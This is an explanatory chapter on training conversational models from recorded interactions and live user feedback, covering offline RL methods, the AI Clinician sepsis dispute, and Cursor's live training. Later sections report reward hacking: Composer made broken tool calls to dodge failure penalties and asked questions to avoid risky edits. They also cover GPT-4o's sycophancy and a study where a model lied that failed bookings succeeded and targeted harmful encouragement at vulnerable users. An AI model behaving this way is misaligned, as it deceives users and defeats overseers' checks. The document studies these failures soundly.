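Importance weighting gives a recorded conversation more weight if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the old one was. In the form that Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) use in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, the estimated return of a new policy π is

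V(π) ≈ average over records of (w × R)

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / π₀(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(aₙ | hₙ) / π₀(aₙ | hₙ)]

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the records, R is the return of a conversation, aₜ is the reply at turn t, and hₜ is the conversation up to that point. The probabilities of the customer's messages cancel because they are the same under both policies. Like the policy gradient, the method therefore needs no model of the customer.

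Suppose the shop has 1,000 short conversations in which staff asked for the customer's size 20 percent of the time and guessed it the rest of the time. Of the 200 customers they asked, 150 got the right shoes, as did 200 of the other 800. The new policy asks 80 percent of the time, so each conversation with a question gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each one with a guess gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new policy's estimated success rate is (4 × 150 + 0.25 × 200)/1,000, or 65 percent, compared with 35 percent for the staff.

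The method works well for one decision, but the weights multiply over a conversation. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the old policy took half the time, at each of ten turns. Only about one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 follows the new policy throughout. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 98 would have a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero. If 60 percent of the 98 succeeded, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 points. With twenty turns, the shop would probably have no matching conversations. Free text makes this worse, because the old policy would have produced any particular wording far less than half the time.

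Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the ratios by using the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. Replacing each conversation's weight u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the new policy's return. Raising this bound amounts to maximizing

average over records of R × [log π(a₁ | h₁) + … + log π(aₙ | hₙ)]

This is ordinary imitation learning, except that better conversations count for more. The bound is close when the policies are similar, but it replaces a probability ratio of 1,024 with a weight of 7.9. The method is therefore best suited to modest changes to the policy.

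A version that standardizes the rewards had the highest accuracy in seven of 12 comparisons on question-answering tasks. On the MMLU knowledge test with written reasoning, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 27.7 to 70.3 percent. But GPT-4o's rating of the conversations fell slightly, from 5.87 to 5.59 out of 10, so part of the gain may come from giving the final answer in a form the checker could read. The "user" in these records was a script that asked for an answer, encouraged more thought and asked again. The version with standardized rewards also needs several attempts at the same task, which logs of real conversations don't contain.

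### Estimating the value of each reply

Value learning makes better use of long conversations because it learns from single turns. It trains a network to predict Q(h, a), the return to expect after giving reply a in conversation h and continuing well from there. Each recorded turn supplies a target:

Q(h, a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(h′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the conversation after the person has answered, and a′ is any reply the assistant might give next. In the ten-turn example, the records contain a million turns, and about half of them show the wanted action. The network can also give credit to a good question in a conversation that later failed, if similar conversations went on to succeed.

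The maximum is the weakness because it ranges over every possible reply, including ones that no agent ever gave, and the network can only extrapolate the values of those. Suppose ten untried replies are all worth 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average 0.81. The maximum selects the reply whose value is most overestimated, and the formula then passes that inflated value back to earlier turns.

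In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try an overrated reply, get a low reward and lower its estimate of the reply's value. A fixed record never provides that correction. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the errors can compound until training diverges, and notes that the problem is severe in dialogue, where the number of possible replies is practically infinite.

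### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α × [log Σₐ e^Q(h, a) − average of Q(h, a) over the recorded replies]

The penalty's first term grows with the highest values the network assigns to any reply, and its second term grows with the values of replies in the data. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the value of a reply that makes up a larger share of the total e^Q than of the data.

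In the shoe example, asking is worth 0.75 and guessing 0.25. Suppose the network also gives a value of 0.9 to canceling the order, which no agent tried. Canceling has 42 percent of the total e^Q but appears in none of the records, so the penalty lowers its value and no data raise it again. Asking has 36 percent of the total but only 20 percent of the records, so the penalty lowers its value too. The recorded successes counteract this, but if α is too large, the method undervalues a good reply just because few agents used it. Wei and colleagues note that such penalties are hard to tune and can be overly pessimistic.

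Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) never evaluates an unrecorded reply. It replaces the maximum with V(h), a value that leans toward the better replies in the records. For each recorded reply, let u = Q(h, a) − V(h). Training minimizes

m × u² if u is positive, and (1 − m) × u² if u is negative

If m is 0.5, V is the plain average, which is 0.35 in the shoe example. If m is 0.9, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when V is too low as when it is too high, and V rises to about 0.60. At 0.99 it reaches 0.73, close to the value of asking, 0.75. The training target for Q is then r + γV(h′), which involves only replies that somebody gave.

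The method trains a policy to imitate the records, weighting each reply by e^(β(Q − V)). With β = 5, a question counts about 12 times as much as a guess, and the share of questions rises from 20 to 75 percent. A policy trained this way can be much better than the average agent, but the records provide no evidence about replies that no agent used.

### Hidden reasons for past decisions

All of these methods assume that the records contain whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. Human decisions often depend on something else. Suppose call center agents can hear when a caller is angry, and offer a discount to 80 percent of angry callers but only 20 percent of calm ones. The transcripts don't record tone of voice. Among 1,000 callers, this many remained customers:

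| Caller | Discount offered | No discount |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Calm | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All callers | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The discount helps both groups by 10 points, but hidden confounding makes it appear to do 20 points of harm in the transcripts. More transcripts would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Conservative and implicit Q-learning would not correct it either, because they address replies that are rare in the data, and both replies here are common.

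Logs from a language model can avoid the problem of unrecorded influences if the company keeps everything the model received as input, because the logs then include all the information behind each reply. Records of human experts are often the most valuable, but they don't offer this protection, since experts may act on information that isn't in the record.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about learning from records concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give patients fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on part of a database of 17,083 intensive care admissions. For every four-hour period, they assigned each patient's condition to one of 750 states and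 the treatment to one of 25 dose combinations. The policy earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

The team then used a form of importance weighting to evaluate the policy on 79,073 admissions to other units. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended. The university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat doctors' decisions 98 percent of the time.

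The estimate was large enough to warrant caution. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8 percent, roughly half the in-hospital death rate of 16.4 percent in those records. Attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for more than a decade, so such a large benefit from better dosing would have been remarkable.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the original paper also reported a score for a policy of never giving either drug. This policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the original team had built. The critics traced this result to the evaluation method. Importance weighting gives almost no weight to a patient whose doctor departed from the policy being evaluated, so difficult cases barely lower a policy's score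 if it recommends something different from what the doctors did.

They also raised the problem of confounding. The sickest patients receive the most treatment and die most often, so a policy may learn to associate treatment with death. Summarizing the data in four-hour periods can also hide why a treatment was given. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same period, the summary may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug.

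In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues explained that the score for giving no drugs came only from patients who had received none, and these were the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias couldn't explain their own policy's score, since it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. The critics' attempt to reproduce the work had also used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

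The reply's point about the reproduction is fair, but its explanation of the no-drug score supports the critics' main argument by confirming that the method can score two policies on very different patients. Recommending more drugs rules out one form of this bias but not others. The records averaged about 14 steps per patient, so even if doctors had given the recommended combination half the time at each step, only about five of the 79,073 admissions would have matched the recommendations throughout.

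Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their model of the patients predicted a death rate of 22.47 percent, compared with the true rate of 22.5 percent. But that simulation followed the doctors' decisions, so it can't confirm the predictions for treatments that doctors seldom chose. The team had excluded very rare treatments for this reason. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. The evidence is thinner for the other 237.

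Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to treat patients. According to the UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the next step was to run it in two hospital groups without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units.

Doctors at the bedside will have trouble judging the AI Clinician's advice, because a policy that improves on normal care must sometimes recommend something unusual. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that sepsis treatment arguably has no agreed correct answer to check such a recommendation against. A review from May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment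 as retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses. It is not yet known whether following the AI Clinician would save lives.

### From chatbots to persuasion

Researchers began applying these methods to neural chatbots at about the same time. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) put chatbots online, recorded their conversations with people, and computed rewards from the logs, for example for positive language. As precautions, they used a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to a pretrained language model, and they took the lowest of several slightly different estimates of each value. In a follow-up, *Human-Centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 80 people rated the resulting chatbots, and the method did significantly better than earlier offline methods.

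Snell and colleagues (2022) adapted implicit Q-learning to text and called the method implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). It treats every token as an action and learns Q and V from recorded text. During generation, ILQL multiplies the language model's usual probability for each token by e^(β(Q − V)), so the learned values steer a model that already writes fluently. This resembles the formula that kept Diplodocus close to human play.

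*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies implicit Q-learning to a much smaller set of actions. An operator has to persuade residents to flee a wildfire. At each turn, the learned policy selects one of a few persuasion styles, and a language model writes the message in that style. The policy learned from recorded exercises in which people played the operator, with a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave.

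With people playing the residents, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations. The same language model succeeded in 42 without recorded examples, and in 35 when it could look up examples but didn't choose among styles. DiPS led the plain model by only two conversations, so the human test doesn't establish that learning from the records helped. The lead may be small partly because each training conversation used a single style, matched to the resident, so the records contain little evidence of how the same resident would have reacted to another style.

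In an earlier simulation, the plain model did best and DiPS did worst. Zhang and colleagues then gave the simulated residents more specific obstacles to leaving and gave DiPS fuller descriptions of its styles, and DiPS came first with 92 percent. Because they made these changes in response to the human results, the new simulation's agreement with those results is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

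### Rewards from an expert's later questions

Wei and colleagues at Alibaba avoid estimating long-term values. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, assumes that an expert's later questions show what was worth finding out earlier. They trained on 1,600 real conversations in which pharmacists questioned patients before recommending a medicine, and tested on another 400.

The program cuts each conversation at every turn. A language model reads the part after the cut and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to obtain. If there are any, the right decision at the cut is to continue, and otherwise it is to stop. The assistant sees only the part before the cut, and writes a question along with its own decision to continue or stop. A second use of the language model grades the question as 1 if it targets a fact on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Apart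 from a small adjustment for format and length, the reward is

R = S × (1 + βA)

where S is 1 if the decision to continue or stop is right and 0 if it isn't, A is the grade of the question, and β sets how much the question matters.

Suppose a patient has had a cold for two days, and the pharmacist next asks about fever and then about a cough. With β = 1, an assistant that asks about the cough first receives a reward of 2, whereas imitation would have treated that question as a mistake at this point because the pharmacist asked about fever first. A vague question about how the patient feels receives 1.5, an irrelevant question receives 1, and stopping receives 0. If these four responses form a GRPO group, their advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52.

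The model can try any number of questions from the same point in a conversation because the reward doesn't depend on the patient's answer. But this also means the model learns nothing about how patients react to a question, such as whether it confuses or embarrasses them.

Generic facts on the list can also reward the model for asking everyone the same questions. For example, pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine, so if pregnancy is on the list, the model can earn rewards by asking nearly everyone about it. Wei and colleagues tell the language model that writes the lists to leave out such facts, and they adjust its instructions until its lists and grades agree with a small set that people have checked.

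The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Learn-to-Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that precisely target a needed fact | 13% | 8% | 41% |
| Stops when it has enough information | 16% | 74% | 93% |
| Continues when it needs more | 98% | 94% | 94% |

Imitation taught the model when to stop but made its questions worse. When the researchers removed the reward for stopping correctly, the model stopped at the right time in only 2 percent of cases. A model with 32 billion parameters improved similarly, from 13 to 37 percent on questions and from 52 to 88 percent on stopping. But these measures closely resemble the training reward, and they show how well the model follows the pharmacists, not whether patients received the right medicine.

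Alibaba then deployed a 32-billion-parameter version in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. This model's training data were more than 100 times larger and covered ten times as many conditions. In a four-week test, the company split traffic between the new model and the previous one. The new model collected complete information in 93 percent of conversations, and 88 percent of its questions counted as good.

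The share of conversations that led to a purchase was 1.87 times as high as in a service staffed by people. The figure for the human service came from historical data, not the control group, so differences in customers, timing or the service itself could explain some of the gap. A purchase also doesn't show that the medicine was suitable. The paper describes the model's performance as superior to that of human experts in its abstract but comparable in its conclusion, and the evidence better supports "comparable". The deployment does show that a policy trained from records can work in a large service.

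Learn-to-Ask also trains the assistant to copy the experts' habits, such as the pharmacists' tendency to finish in three to five turns. If a pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, the list won't include them, and an assistant that asks about them will receive a lower reward than one that doesn't. Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty for ending a conversation without certain safety questions, but then someone has to decide what a good consultation requires instead of inferring it from the records.

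### Records, simulators and repeated rounds

Recorded interactions have a clear advantage over simulated customers because real people wrote the messages for their own reasons, and the outcome may be a real purchase or recovery. Unlike a record, a simulator can generate a response to a reply that nobody has tried. But a simulator trained on the same logs as a value network predicts the effect of that reply from the same evidence, and a policy can exploit the errors of either one. Cautious offline methods limit this exploitation by staying near the data, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

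The remaining option is to collect new records with the improved policy. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes this further interaction as necessary for learning effective policies. Companies often already do this by releasing a model, logging its conversations for some weeks and then retraining it.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) presents IterPO, a training method built around this cycle. After each release, IterPO trains a network to predict the final result of a conversation from any reply in it. If a negotiation ends at turn 6 with a reward of 0.8, the reply at turn 3 gets a target of 0.9³ × 0.8, or about 0.58. The network then serves as the reward model for ordinary GRPO. From each recorded point, the policy writes several candidate replies, and the network scores them without simulating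 the rest of the conversation.

The method relies on a classical theorem. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's at every point in every conversation, its return over whole conversations is at least as high. This guarantee requires accurate values of Q. The network can learn them from complete results, without the maximum that causes overrating, because the old policy produced the latest records. GRPO can still find new replies that the network overrates, but the next release tests them and corrects the network.

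IterPO had the best results in five of six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. On Deal or No Deal, where two players divide a set of objects, its discounted score rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while GRPO applied to each turn separately reached 0.58. The exception was a game about sharing camping supplies, where IterPO scored 0.45 and another method scored 0.54. The other negotiator was always a language model standing in for the users of a real service, so the experiment tests the training cycle but not its effect on people.

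The cycle also needs varied records. If the released policy nearly always gives the same reply, the network learns little about other replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the assistant's tone, length and other habits while it collects data. The data would then come from a more varied policy than the one being improved, so the network would again need importance weights or a similar correction. In a real service, some customers would also receive replies that the company expects to be worse.

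## Learning from users' reactions to a deployed model

Retraining a released model on its logs usually takes a company weeks per round. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut this to hours by training on how programmers react to its models. Real users supply both the responses and the reward, so this training doesn't need a simulated user, but what the model learns depends on what the users' reactions measure.

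### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simple reward can teach this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

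0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it jumps to another part of the code.

Each programmer sees only one suggestion at a given point, so Cursor can't compare a group of attempts as GRPO does. Training instead averages over a huge number of programmers and files. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 75,600 conversations to distinguish a satisfaction rate of 60 percent from one of 59 percent. Tab receives about 4,600 requests a second. Even if only one in ten led to a visible suggestion, Cursor would collect 75,600 reactions in under three minutes.

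The training needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. Jackson and colleagues don't describe a controlled experiment, though, so other differences between the two models may have contributed.

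### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Composer learns mostly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer, so they continue training the model on live use. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, convert users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for new faults and release it.

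In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, a model from early 2026, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but the data come from people doing their own work.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One was to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded every training example with a broken tool call, so making one let Composer avoid the penalty for an unsuccessful attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

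The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score but a question couldn't. Composer increasingly asked questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Tab's reward can reasonably give a score of zero for showing nothing, because that doesn't interrupt anyone, but a needless question interrupts the programmer and should be penalized. Ordinary RLVR has the opposite fault, since it gives no credit for a useful question.

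Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users object to it. This is true only if the objections affect the reward. In both cases they didn't affect it enough, so Cursor had to correct the training system.

Code suggestions suit live training unusually well. The programmer reacts to a single suggestion within seconds, acceptance means much the same thing for every user, and a bad suggestion does little harm. Composer's feedback arrives within about an hour and is harder to interpret, because an edit may stay in the code only because nobody has noticed a bug in it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. For the student learning fractions, nobody can tell whether the tutoring worked even by the end of the session.

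Cursor still used simulation after it introduced live training. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company attributes a later model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

### Complaints and corrections in conversation

Chat users don't press Tab to accept a reply, but they often write what was wrong with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27 percent were opening requests and 40 percent were new requests later in the conversation. Another 26.5 percent repeated or refined a request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and only 1.25 percent contained praise.

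Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), uses this material in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory reply using the user's feedback, and training favors the rewrite over the original. The second also works for requests that received no feedback. A language model summarizes the user's preferences from past conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to score 64 candidate replies. Training then favors the highest-scoring reply over the lowest.

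Both versions use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula, but the score of a reply is

β × log [π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

where π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. The score measures how much more likely the reply has become, so raising the preferred reply's score changes the policy directly.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones:

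| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9% |
| Rewards that consider the user's history | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on information about the particular user. The feedback added 5.7 points and the history 3.4. The rewrites also needed careful filtering by reward models. Without it, they raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, because many users gave poor or inconsistent feedback.

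Ten people also judged 50 replies each and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6 and 74.0 percent of the time. They didn't compare RLHI with the models trained without user information, so their judgments confirm that the training helped but not that the users' feedback was the reason. All of this training used old logs in which Llama had rewritten the assistant's replies, so some complaints may fit the new replies less well than the original ones. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a model that learns continually from its own users.

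### Self-distillation from the user's reply

A language model can often correct its answer after reading a user's complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train the model without a reward model or a rewritten answer. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word.

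The training program first records how likely the model was to write each token of its answer. It then adds the complaint to the original prompt, as a hint about what the user will write later, and has the same model recompute the probability of each token. The model doesn't write a new answer. The advantage of token i is

Aᵢ = log [probability with the user's reply / probability without it]

With invented probabilities, the first few tokens might look like this:

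| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

The update makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so next time the model is more inclined to stop after one word. This is called self-distillation because the model learns to imitate a better-informed version of itself. GRPO would give all these tokens the same advantage and need several attempts at the question. Self-distillation needs only one attempt and one reply, which is all a real conversation provides. If the user changes the subject, the two sets of probabilities are usually close, and the model learns little.

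The team trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat. Most of their experiments used conversations selected for signs of feedback, but they also tried a random sample. For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
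| Hard mathematics and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the data required no labels. A 4-billion-parameter model improved more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, and got slightly worse on hard prompts. When the researchers trained it to imitate the assistant's recorded answers instead, its score on general requests fell to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' replies and not from copying the answers. The answers were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose token probabilities weren't available, so the team couldn't use importance weighting to correct for the difference between those models' policies and the policy being trained.

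The method can discourage the assistant from asking for information it needs. Suppose it asks Dana what size she needs and she answers "9". A copy of the model that is given her answer in advance has less reason to ask, so it may give the question a lower probability, and training would then make the assistant less likely to ask it. The method also depends on how the model interprets complaints. If a student wrongly insists that 2/5 was correct, a model that tends to agree with users could learn to abandon the right answer.

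Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 percent of the time. The adapted model also adjusted when the user's preference reversed. But the user and the judge were both instances of the same language model, so a real person with less consistent tastes might be harder to learn from.

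### Why feedback is noisy

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message after the first in 108 conversations and found such feedback in more than half of the later ones. It was difficult to detect automatically, and GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55 percent of the messages as praise, complaint or neither.

Praise could also be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training a model toward praised replies and away from criticized ones gave mixed results.

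The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either with or without the complaint in view, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate them. With the WildChat data, the scores were:

| Model and test | Complaint hidden | Complaint in view |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
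| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to guess what users want but haven't said, which does harm when a request already states everything. A user who asks for a chart and then complains that the y-axis has no label reveals a wish that many others share, but a complaint that the chart isn't purple reveals very little about what the next user wants.

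### Training for approval

As with LLM judges, a consistent bias in users' reactions does more harm than random noise. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days after completing the release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, with 0.74 against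 0.58. At 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.65.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The live comparison had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

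OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems, even when user tests look good.

An earlier experiment shows more directly how training on approval can reward deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

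In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use with the model. Most gave good ratings to responsible advice, but a few preferred to have their harmful behavior encouraged. Even when only 2 percent of users preferred this, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still treating everyone else appropriately. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 point for the 2 percent and lowers it by 1 for the rest. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, but encouraging only the 2 percent would raise it by 0.02, so training rewards the model for telling the groups apart.

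This targeting also made the problem hard to detect. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, because the tests lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the booking task's training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

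Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. It also used models that are now old. But it shows that a small group can shape how a model treats people like them, without much effect on the averages a company would normally check.

### Training for persuasion and clicks

A change of opinion is another measurable reaction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change the person's opinion. At each turn, a language model then wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model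 picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method favors the same qualities in a reply that training would, but it leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

With two Llama models, the selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations didn't significantly increase persuasion, but it raised accuracy by 4.89 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how their training differed, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the differences.

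Models were more persuasive when they included more factual claims, but they also tended to make more mistakes. In the setups that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average. The false claims themselves may not have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. A reward can therefore reduce accuracy without favoring falsehoods, if it favors something that tends to come with them.

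An advertising trial on Facebook shows that training on people's reactions can also achieve its stated aim. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The researchers paired texts that advertisers had tested with the same picture and audience, treated the one with more clicks per view as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the starting model.

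Old advertisements are unusually good data for this. Thousands of people see each text, so individual differences average out, and the alternative texts differ only in their wording. These alternatives resemble the group of attempts that GRPO requires.

In early 2024 Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained only by imitation. Over ten weeks, the new model raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers given the new model also created 18.5 percent more versions of their texts. Facebook favors the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

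The trial involved real people and a reward learned from real people, which is rare in this field. But the model wrote single texts and didn't have to respond to anyone. An advertiser also had to approve each text before it ran. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. The trial doesn't show whether sales rose or whether the new texts were as accurate as the old ones.

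### Learning on the job

Patel wants models to learn much more from deployment than which suggestions people accept. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines an AI in late 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the week went well, the developer would train what the AI learned into the model's weights. Successful work would then prepare the model for slightly different work, and its abilities would gradually spread beyond the tasks a program can check.

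He argues that the most useful information, such as how an organization works and which mistakes the model tends to make there, appears only on the job. Keeping all of it in the context window would take too much memory. By his figures, Llama 3 70B needs about 320 kilobytes for each token of context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens.

The main obstacle is how little data each user provides. Cursor Tab works because it learns one skill from hundreds of millions of requests a day, while one thumbs up or down a week gives at most 52 bits a year. Patel proposes self-distillation, which trains the model without the week's context to make the same predictions as the model that has it. The rating is used only to decide whether to learn from the week, and what the model learns comes from the work itself. This provides a signal for every token, but the signal becomes less useful once the model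 being trained makes a mistake that the model with the context would have avoided.

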